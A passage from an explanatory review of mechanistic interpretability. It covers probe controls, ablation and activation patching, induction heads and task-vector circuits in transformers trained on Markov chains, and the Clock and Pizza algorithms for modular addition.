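They tried these tests on 25 small transformers trained on $y = wx$. Most of the larger ones represented $w$, but only four fully passed the fourth test, and five more partly passed it.

The main system studied was a mass on a frictionless spring. The network receives the position and velocity at regular intervals and predicts the next pair. Every candidate method uses the time step $\Delta t$ and a matrix $A$ that describes the spring. A linear multistep method combines several past states using $A\Delta t$. A Taylor expansion adds up terms in $(A\Delta t)^j$, and the probe's target was the $j = 3$ term. The exact method multiplies the current state by the matrix exponential $e^{A\Delta t}$. The table shows the scores for each criterion, where higher is better.

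| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable by a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlated with accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Explains the activations | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Intervention succeeds | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

A score of 0.66 does not by itself show that the network uses the multistep method, because the quantities that different methods compute are related. For a spring with frequency 1, the entries of the matrix exponential are $\cos\Delta t$ and $\pm\sin\Delta t$. If $\Delta t$ is spread evenly over one full oscillation, $\sin\Delta t$ alone accounts for 61% of the variance in $\Delta t$, so a probe for $\Delta t$ would score fairly well even on a network that stores only the sine.

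Kantamneni and colleagues checked for this by generating artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two quantities scored about as well on these as on the real network, so their scores are probably by-products of the matrix exponential. This control is very useful and needs only a list of rival hypotheses and a little simulation.

This approach can identify the right method only if that method is on the list. When friction was added, the scores for reading the quantities fell to between 0.25 and 0.54, and the three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may be using a method they hadn't considered.

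When something simple, such as position in the sequence, might explain a probe's success, researchers can hold it fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising position. To control for this, the labels are shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, so they were detecting something more than position.

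### Present but unused

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied probes to language models with no training on the task. (This is a different Dai from the one behind the fine-tuning proposal.) Their sequences came from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The ideal predictor keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far.

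The candidates were:

- the ideal predictor, which knows all the true probabilities;
- Baum–Welch, which repeatedly re-estimates those probabilities from the sequence;
- spectral methods, which turn counts of symbol pairs and triples into matrices that update a belief;
- linear n-gram methods, in which each of the last $n$ symbols contributes separately to the prediction;
- nonlinear n-gram methods, which can treat every combination of the last $n$ symbols differently.

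Dai and colleagues compared these with 12 language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models. Most of the language models approached the ideal predictor on long sequences, but no practical algorithm matched the language models in every case. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicts well from very short sequences, whereas the language models improve gradually.

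They then probed the 28-layer Qwen-3-1.7B for two quantities from each algorithm. The first was its belief or, for the n-gram methods, its prediction. The second was its operator, the matrices it learns from the sequence and uses to make predictions. Before fitting each probe, they reduced the activations to the few directions in which they varied most, so that the probe couldn't rely on parts of the residual stream that vary little. On a three-state example, 243 of the 2,048 directions were enough to read the ideal belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward.

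To test whether the model used the information that probes could read, the researchers patched in activations from a run on a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed to match. In later layers it did. In layers 0 to 2, when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, probes could read the belief about the hidden state, but even replacing the whole activation vector didn't change the prediction. Probabilities based only on the latest symbol were also easy to read on such data, but patching them had essentially no effect. When the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, the same patch worked almost as well as patching the ideal belief. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, probes could read the belief but no patch worked.

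These failures are strong evidence that a readable quantity may play no part in the prediction. However, the patch changed only one position, so the early-layer result could also occur because later layers rebuilt the old belief from the positions before it.

Of the candidates other than the ideal belief, the n-gram quantity affected the output most. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations based on a limited window of recent symbols, similar to what gradient descent would produce. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because for the n-gram methods they patched the method's own next-symbol prediction. In late layers, that prediction is close to the model's output, so the result partly repeats the comparison of outputs. The method's learned weights would be a better test of whether the model follows the method's steps, but the only evidence for those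 weights is that a probe could read them.

### Quantities the probe cannot read

A linear probe fails if the network stores the quantity in a nonlinear form. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested for combinations of $w$, $w^2$ and higher powers, and a few of their regression networks appeared to store $w^2$. When they tried to set $w$ to 0.5 in these networks, the outputs were consistent with both 0.5 and −0.5, as one would expect because $w^2$ doesn't record the sign of $w$.

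The quantity may also exist only at another stage of the network. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model. Its outputs matched a nonlinear n-gram predictor with a cosine similarity of about 1.0. But just after attention, the activations matched the linear version better (0.95, against 0.76 for the nonlinear one). The likely explanation is that attention gathers the recent symbols and the MLP then combines them. A researcher who probed only between attention and the MLP might have wrongly ruled out the nonlinear method, when the network had not finished computing it.

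*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) studies a problem where the best classifier is known from theory. A two-layer network is given 32 labelled points from two groups and has to classify a new point $x$. The best classifier uses the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable $x$ is under one group than the other. If the groups have centres $k + \mu$ and $k - \mu$ and the same spread, the ratio is $2\mu \cdot (x - k)$. If both groups are centred at zero but have different spreads, the ratio depends on $x$ only through its squared length $\|x\|^2$.

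On the task with different spreads, the network scored 83.0%, against 84.0% for a classifier that knows the true parameters. Its output ranked the points almost exactly as the true ratio does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On the task with different centres, it scored 78.3% against 84.6%. Most of that gap is regret that no method could avoid, although Chaudhry and Gadkari took it as a sign that the network only approximates the best rule. Estimates of the centres from 32 examples in 16 dimensions are noisy, and a rough calculation puts the Bayes predictor at about 79%. The network showed a real weakness when they tripled the typical size of the shift $k$. Its accuracy fell to about 65%, although the change makes the problem hardly any harder for the Bayes predictor.

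Chaudhry and Gadkari used the logit lens, which applies the network's own final readout to earlier layers. On the task with different centres, the lens output began to track the true ratio by the second layer. On the other task, it showed almost no correlation with the ratio until the final output. They suggest that the network computes $\|x\|^2$ first and converts it into a decision at the end. That is plausible, but the logit lens checks only the direction that the final readout uses, so it could miss the squared length if earlier layers represent it in another direction. Training a probe for $\|x\|^2$ at each layer would help to settle this. They acknowledge that their evidence about the mechanism is correlational.

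### What a probe result supports

If a positive result survives the controls, the activations at that layer carry information about the quantity, a simple formula can extract it, and training made it easier to extract. The result supports an algorithm only to the extent that rival algorithms wouldn't produce it too. It also isn't evidence that the network organises its computation around the quantity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can succeed when its target is only one of many things that can be read from a mixture of features. Only an intervention can show that the network uses the quantity.

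A negative result shows only that this kind of probe cannot read the quantity at the place tested. A linear probe can miss even a quantity that the network stores linearly, if the network packs too many quantities into the same dimensions. $R^2$ can also be low just because the quantity barely varies across the test inputs, as Dai and colleagues note.

A negative result is most useful when the hypothesis specifies where a quantity should be stored and in what form. Akyürek and colleagues had constructed transformer weights that would store their two quantities linearly. In the trained network, linear probes recovered those quantities less accurately than MLP probes did, so the network probably did not use those constructions as written, even though its predictions matched least squares.

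## Tracing a circuit by intervention: a model of Markov chains

A probe can read a quantity that the network never uses, so the next step is to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Attention weights show which positions a head takes information from, but they need the same test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and removing the most heavily weighted words often made little difference. These results undermined researchers' early practice of treating attention weights as explanations.

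### Ablation, patching and edges

Ablation overwrites a component's output with an uninformative value. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 4 for half of the inputs and 6 for the other half. What value should replace it?

Zero ablation writes a 0. This is simple and removes the head's whole contribution, but later layers have never received a 0 from this head, so the prediction may get worse because the value is unusual rather than because information is missing. Mean ablation writes a 5, the average over many inputs. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that this comes closer to withholding information, since the average is the most general guess about an unknown value. Mean ablation also keeps whatever is the same for every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this helps to isolate a task. For example, if every input is an English sentence,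 the average preserves general grammatical information and removes only what differs between sentences.

But this head never outputs a 5 either. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, which here would be a 4 or a 6. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this as probably the most principled method, because every replacement value occurs naturally. It requires averaging over many draws, though, and a value from the wrong input can give later layers false information, which may do more damage than giving them none. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that keeps the loss as low as possible, so that any remaining damage can't be due to a badly chosen constant.

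The choice between replacing values with zeros and replacing them with means can decide the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept a small circuit in each of several language models and ablated all other connections. The larger models' accuracy fell below 0.4% with zeros, while accuracy with means ranged from 14% to 68% across the models.

Redundancy can hide a head's importance whichever replacement value a researcher uses. Kadem and Zheng explain that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

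Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Resample ablation does this with a random source run, but researchers can also choose the source run so that the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer. If the model gives that answer, it is much better evidence for the hypothesis than a drop in accuracy, since almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy.

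Both methods can also target a single connection, or edge. Ablating a whole component removes its output for every later component. But each later component receives a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can change one term of that sum for one receiver only:

$$\tilde x = x - (x_{\text{source}} - \bar x_{\text{source}}),$$

where $x$ is the receiver's normal input and $\bar x_{\text{source}}$ is the source's average output. If the input is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and the source of the 2 has an average of 0.5, this receiver gets 6.5. All the others still get 8.

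### Induction heads

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Someone who doesn't know these probabilities can estimate them by counting which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the current symbol is A, and the earlier As were followed by B, C and B. The estimated probability that the next symbol is B is therefore 2/3, and the estimate for C is 1/3.

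A transformer can do this with two attention layers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Previous symbol, copied by layer 1 | – | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Attention from position 7 in layer 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that symbol into a separate part of the vector. In the second layer, the query at position 7 is its own symbol, A, and the keys are the copied symbols. The keys at positions 2, 4 and 6 match, so the head averages the symbols at those positions, which are two Bs and one C. One layer isn't enough, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and before the first layer the vector at position 2 contains no information about the A before it.

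Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in 2021 in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and named the second-layer head an induction head. It works even on random text because it doesn't rely on stored facts about which tokens usually follow which. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to define induction heads. When a random sequence repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes it more probable.

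"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in language models of every size. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In dozens of models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is 1.44 bits), just as induction heads appeared. One-layer models showed neither change. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets a single layer do the matching. With this alteration, the advantage also rose in one-layer models, and it rose earlier in deeper models than it had before.

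The best causal evidence came from small models. Olsson and colleagues zeroed one head's output at a time while keeping the attention weights of later heads unchanged. In models without MLPs, almost all the advantage came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they accounted for most of the advantage was only suggestive. Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate heads in their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those, they relied mainly on timing and analogy with the small models, plus a few examples, such as a head that copies random tokens and also finds the matching word when translating.

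Later ablations in larger models found that many heads contribute to induction, so removing only a few doesn't show the mechanism's full effect. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's improvement on repeated random text, depending on the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, scored 3.7% on an induction test. Removing three heads cut its accuracy to 0.85%, removing eight cut it to 0.1%, and removing eleven cut it to zero.

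*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) raised a bigger problem for the original proposal. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives some examples of a task (ten, in their tests) and then a new case. Earlier work had found that certain heads produce a function vector, or task vector, which compactly encodes the task the examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector to a run without examples makes the model do the task. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, patched in a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

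They compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked near the top on both measures, but the scores were correlated, so removing induction heads could also remove heads that helped to produce function vectors. To avoid this, the researchers kept the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores when they removed induction heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it a lot. Induction heads mattered more on Olsson's measure, at least in the larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three other models.

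So the two findings mostly concern different abilities. Olsson and colleagues were right that induction heads help a model use a long text, but few-shot learning depends more on task vectors. The two may still be related, because many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026, revised November), Gibson, Cui and Reddy studied both mechanisms in a network small enough to trace connection by connection. They generated $K$ Markov chains with ten symbols each. For each symbol in each chain, they drew the ten next-symbol probabilities at random, with every possible combination equally likely. They then trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, on sequences of up to 256 symbols, each generated by one of the $K$ chains,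 chosen at random. In the main experiments, $K$ ranged from 8 to 1,024. They tested the network on both the training chains and chains not used in training.

They compared its predictions with four reference predictors. Two of these are generalising predictors, which estimate the current chain from the sequence alone:

$$\hat p_{\text{1-Gen}}(\tau) = \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + 10}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{2-Gen}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10}.$$

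Here $n_\tau$ is the number of times symbol $\tau$ occurs among the $n$ symbols so far, $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of times $\tau$ has followed the current symbol $\mu$, and $n_\mu$ is the sum of $m_{\tau\mu}$ over all $\tau$. The added ones and tens extend the add-one rule for coins to ten symbols. After A B A C A B A, 1-Gen gives B a probability of 3/17 and 2-Gen gives it 3/13. Both are far below 2/3, the fraction of times B has followed A, because three observations are few when there are ten possible successors.

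The memorising predictors use the probabilities of all $K$ training chains and take a weighted average of the chains' predictions, as the Bayes predictor did for the two coins. In 1-Mem, a chain's weight depends only on how often each symbol occurs, while in 2-Mem it depends on the transitions.

Take two stored chains. In chain X, A leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.3. In chain Y, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. If A is followed by B, C and B in the sequence, those successors have probability 0.108 under X and 0.008 under Y. If both chains fit the rest of the sequence equally well, 2-Mem gives X about 93% of the weight and predicts B with probability 0.57. From the same sequence, 2-Gen gives B a probability of only 3/13, or about 0.23, because it doesn't know the possible chains.

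Only 2-Mem is the Bayes predictor for the training task family, while 2-Gen is the Bayes predictor for the unlimited family from which Gibson and colleagues drew the $K$ chains. The other two ignore the order of the earlier symbols, so they apply Bayes' rule to only part of the data.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* that four algorithms of this kind describe such a network's outputs. In one test, they shuffled the input, which preserves the symbol frequencies but destroys the transitions. If a network uses only frequencies, its outputs should barely change.

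Gibson and colleagues found the same four stages. The network first learned 1-Gen. With few training chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and later to 2-Mem. With more chains, it jumped from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, and could still move on to 2-Mem if training lasted long enough.

### The circuit behind each predictor

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 connections, treating the query, key and value parts of attention separately. They ran the network on 512 sequences, replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over the batch, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections with the largest effects formed a draft circuit.

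They then ablated everything outside the draft circuit at once and tried adding or removing single connections. This catches mistakes that testing one connection at a time would miss, such as leaving out two connections that can stand in for each other. These tests led to corrections in three of the four circuits. The table summarises the results.

| Predictor | Attention, layer 1 | Attention, layer 2 | MLPs |
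|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Averages all symbols | Not needed | Turn the frequencies into a prediction |
| 2-Gen | Copies the previous symbol | Averages the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current symbol | Encode pairs, then turn the average into a prediction |
| 1-Mem | Averages all symbols | Minor role | Recognise the chain and look up what follows the current symbol |
| 2-Mem | Copies the previous symbol | Averages all encoded pairs | Encode pairs, then recognise the chain and look up what follows the current symbol |

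The 2-Gen circuit is a variant of the induction head. In the usual account, the second attention layer works directly with the symbols and with what the first layer copied. In the trained network, the first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second attention layer takes its queries, keys and values from this encoding. The head still averages over what followed the current symbol, and the second MLP converts this average into a prediction. Attention weights alone wouldn't have shown that the second attention layer uses the MLP's encoding.

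The 2-Mem circuit starts in the same way but doesn't search for matches. Its second attention layer spreads its weight over the whole sequence and averages the encoded pairs into a task vector $u$, which the second MLP decodes together with the current symbol $s_n$:

$$u = \frac{E(s_1, s_2) + E(s_2, s_3) + \dots + E(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n-1}, \qquad \hat p = D(u, s_n).$$

The function $E$ is the encoding by the first MLP, and $D$ is the decoding by the second.

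The encoding has to be nonlinear. In a sequence that contains the pairs AA and BB equally often, half of the first symbols and half of the second symbols are A. The same is true of a sequence that contains AB and BA equally often. If the code for a pair were the sum of a code for its first symbol and a code for its second, the two sequences would have the same average code, and the network couldn't distinguish a chain that tends to repeat symbols from one that alternates. The MLP can give each pair a code that isn't such a sum, so the average keeps information about the transitions.

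### Swapping the task vector

Activation patching can test this account of 2-Mem. If the second MLP gets information about which chain applies only from the task vector, then replacing that vector should change which chain the MLP uses but not the current symbol.

Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain, replacing that layer's outputs with the saved ones. The network predicted as 2-Mem would if it had identified the chain from the first sequence but took the current symbol from the second. In the earlier example, a network reading chain X would give B a probability near 0.6 when the current symbol is A. With the outputs saved from chain Y, that probability would be near 0.1.

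This is strong evidence for the proposed circuit, because the patch produced the specific prediction that the circuit implies rather than merely damaging the network. The same experiment worked for 1-Mem, with the output of the first attention layer as the task vector.

The patch doesn't show whether the vector contains the transition statistics themselves or identifies the stored chain that produced them. The two are closely related, so a probe for one would partly succeed on a vector designed for the other. To allow for this, Gibson and colleagues trained separate small networks to build the best vector for each purpose and used those vectors as benchmarks. Transition statistics were always harder to read from the transformer's vector than from the one built to identify chains. The chain's identity was easier to read from the transformer's vector than from the one built for transition statistics,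 provided that $K$ wasn't too large for the size of the network. The task vector therefore seems to encode which training chains are probable.

The evidence for the complete circuit is weaker than the evidence for the task vector. Gibson and colleagues traced 2-Mem in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the same small circuit performed poorly on its own, and restoring good predictions took many more connections. Swapping the task vector still worked in those networks, so they appear to collect information about the chain in one place, but other parts of the computation use more connections than the diagram shows.

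### How the first circuit gets ahead

Whether the network goes from 1-Gen to 1-Mem or to 2-Gen depends on a threshold of about 94 training chains. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the random seed. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different seeds, some formed an induction head early, and others still hadn't formed one after 50,000 training steps.

They explain this as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two developing circuits,

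$$\hat p = \vartheta\, \hat p_a + (1-\vartheta)\, \hat p_b .$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The value of $\vartheta$ also scales how strongly training improves each circuit. At $\vartheta = 0.9$, the effect is multiplied by 0.9 for circuit $a$ and by 0.1 for circuit $b$. A small early lead can grow in this way until the other circuit practically stops developing. Memorising takes longer as the number of chains $K$ grows, but the induction head takes about the same time for any $K$, so it gains the early lead when there are enough chains.

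It isn't obvious how an induction head gets started at all. Copying the previous symbol seems useless until the second layer looks for matches, and matching seems useless until the first layer has copied something. Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified attention-only network with two main quantities: $\delta$, the first layer's preference for the previous position, and $\beta$, the second layer's preference for matches. When both are zero, the network simply averages all the symbols. Their initial growth rates are approximately

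$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N},$$

where $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $F_1$ and $I$ are positive numbers that depend on the chains.

The number $F_1$ comes from a small bias in random ten-symbol chains, whose average probability of returning to the same symbol after two steps is about 10.8% rather than 10%. Attending to the previous symbol therefore helps slightly even without any matching. A similarly weak correlation causes $\beta$ to increase. Both $\delta$ and $\beta$ grow slowly until the softmax begins to sharpen the attention, and then the loss drops suddenly. When the researchers resampled the second-to-last symbol to remove the two-step bias, $\delta$ grew with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it, as the theory predicted.

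However, the theory's prediction of how the waiting time depends on sequence length failed with rotary position encoding, a common way to give attention the distance between two positions. The transformer in the main experiments uses this encoding, so the theory gives a plausible reason why its induction head starts to form but doesn't predict when this happens.

Two further interventions tested the race. In the first, Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head by cutting the training signal for attention to the previous symbol to a tenth, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP a label for the true chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first test is cleaner because it doesn't change what the network computes from a given set of weights, so the network can still represent exactly the same solutions. The label makes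 memorising more accurate as well as faster, so some of the tenfold rise may come from a better final solution.

When the number of training chains is between 94 and a second threshold of about 7,000, the network learns 2-Gen first, although 2-Mem would eventually have a lower loss on those chains. If training stops early, the network is left with the induction head, which predicts the training chains less well than 2-Mem would but predicts new chains better.

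### When memorising stops paying

Above the second threshold, the network should never switch to 2-Mem. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long a network took to go from learning 2-Gen to beating it on the training chains, and found that this time grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$. Another estimate, based on the shrinking share of chains that the network memorises, was about 5,000.

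They attribute this limit to capacity. In a simplified version of the 2-Mem circuit, adding a layer to the MLP that encodes pairs hardly changed the threshold. Removing a hidden layer from the MLP that decodes the task vector lowered the threshold about tenfold, and shrinking the task vector also lowered it. Recognising a chain is apparently much easier than storing and retrieving the probabilities of thousands of chains.

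The simplified circuit cannot form an induction head. But when $K$ was very large and the task vector had about 100 dimensions, enough for all ten-by-ten transition probabilities, its predictions unexpectedly approached those of 2-Gen, even on new chains. The full transformer also learned to predict like 2-Gen when the researchers forced its second attention layer to average uniformly and made the network wide enough. Matching 2-Gen is therefore not enough to show that a network contains an induction head.

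## Reconstructing how models do arithmetic

When a network predicts Markov chains, researchers must work out which function it computes as well as how. With arithmetic they already know the function, because a network that always adds correctly must be computing addition. But there are many ways to add, so they still have to find out which one the network uses.

### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest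 until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

To find the method, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, to the vectors that represent the numbers. A wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113. The trained vectors contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas random vectors would contain all of them in similar amounts. The later parts of the network mainly used five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

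At each frequency, the network stores a number $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. This is a point on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score,

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

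and adds up the scores from the different frequencies. The score is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Computing it takes only a weighted sum of the two values from the previous step, so the output weights can do it. The multiplications in the first two formulas are the hard part.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, the point for 3 is (−0.901, 0.434) and the point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which is the point for 1. The scores for each possible answer are:

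| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| $k=3$ | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer a lead of only 0.38, but the closest wrong answer differs from one frequency to the next. Adding the scores from all three raises the lead to 3.5. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a much smaller lead, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets this score, because 14 × 8 = 112, and 113 would be a full turn. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35.

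### Testing the reconstruction

The five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that matched the predicted waves in $a+b$. They then ablated parts of the computation:

| Change | Loss on test pairs (nats) |
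|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73, so without those ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing everything else lowers the loss. Together, these results are very strong evidence that the network's answers come from waves at these frequencies.

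The evidence on how the network multiplies is less complete. In two of the four attention heads, both the attention weights and the values contain waves of the same frequency, so each head's output includes products of those waves. But these heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the MLP must form most of the products for the other three. Most of the MLP's neurons closely fit formulas containing such products, but the fit doesn't show how the MLP computes them.

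The same ablations explained the delayed jump in accuracy. The network memorised the training pairs in about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the five-frequency circuit formed and the network came to rely on it even for the training pairs, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy on new pairs rose only when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that were interfering.

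### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in four more networks that differed only in their random seeds. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named it the Clock and showed that a small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention weights fixed at a constant. Both kinds of network arranged the numbers in circles.

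With constant attention, the network can only add or average the two points before the MLP. The average is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big),\; \sin\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)\Big).$$

For all pairs with the same sum, this point lies on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore only has to determine which line the point is closest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza it is in. This requires absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, and no multiplication of the inputs. The resulting score is approximately

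$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor distinguishes the Pizza from the Clock. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. Both algorithms choose correctly, so researchers have to compare their scores rather than their accuracy to tell which one a model uses.

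Zhong and colleagues turned this into two measurements. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends mainly on $a-b$, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for $a$ affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the vector for $b$. The effects should match in the Pizza, which averages the vectors first, but not in the Clock. Gradient symmetricity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

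They also restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% would have looked like reasonable support for the Clock.

When Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share. Many networks used neither algorithm, at least in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how those networks add, so even for this simple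 task the known algorithms describe a minority of the solutions.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication use the same algorithm as networks trained on modular addition, applied to exponents. Every nonzero number modulo 7, for instance, is a power of 3 after taking remainders: $2 = 3^2$, $6 = 3^3$ and $5 = 3^5$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and get $3^5 = 5$. Researchers had concluded that the multiplication networks used a different method that was harder to interpret, because they appeared to use every frequency. This was an artefact of using the wrong Fourier transform. When the numbers are ordered by exponent rather than by size, only a few frequencies remain and the addition algorithm becomes recognisable.

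### A helix in language models

Language models learn ordinary, non-modular addition from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the vector for a number $a$ is close to a linear function of nine quantities: $a$ itself, plus $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, because it circles while moving along a line. The periods suit decimal numbers. For example, period 10 gives the last digit, and period 2 gives whether the number is even.

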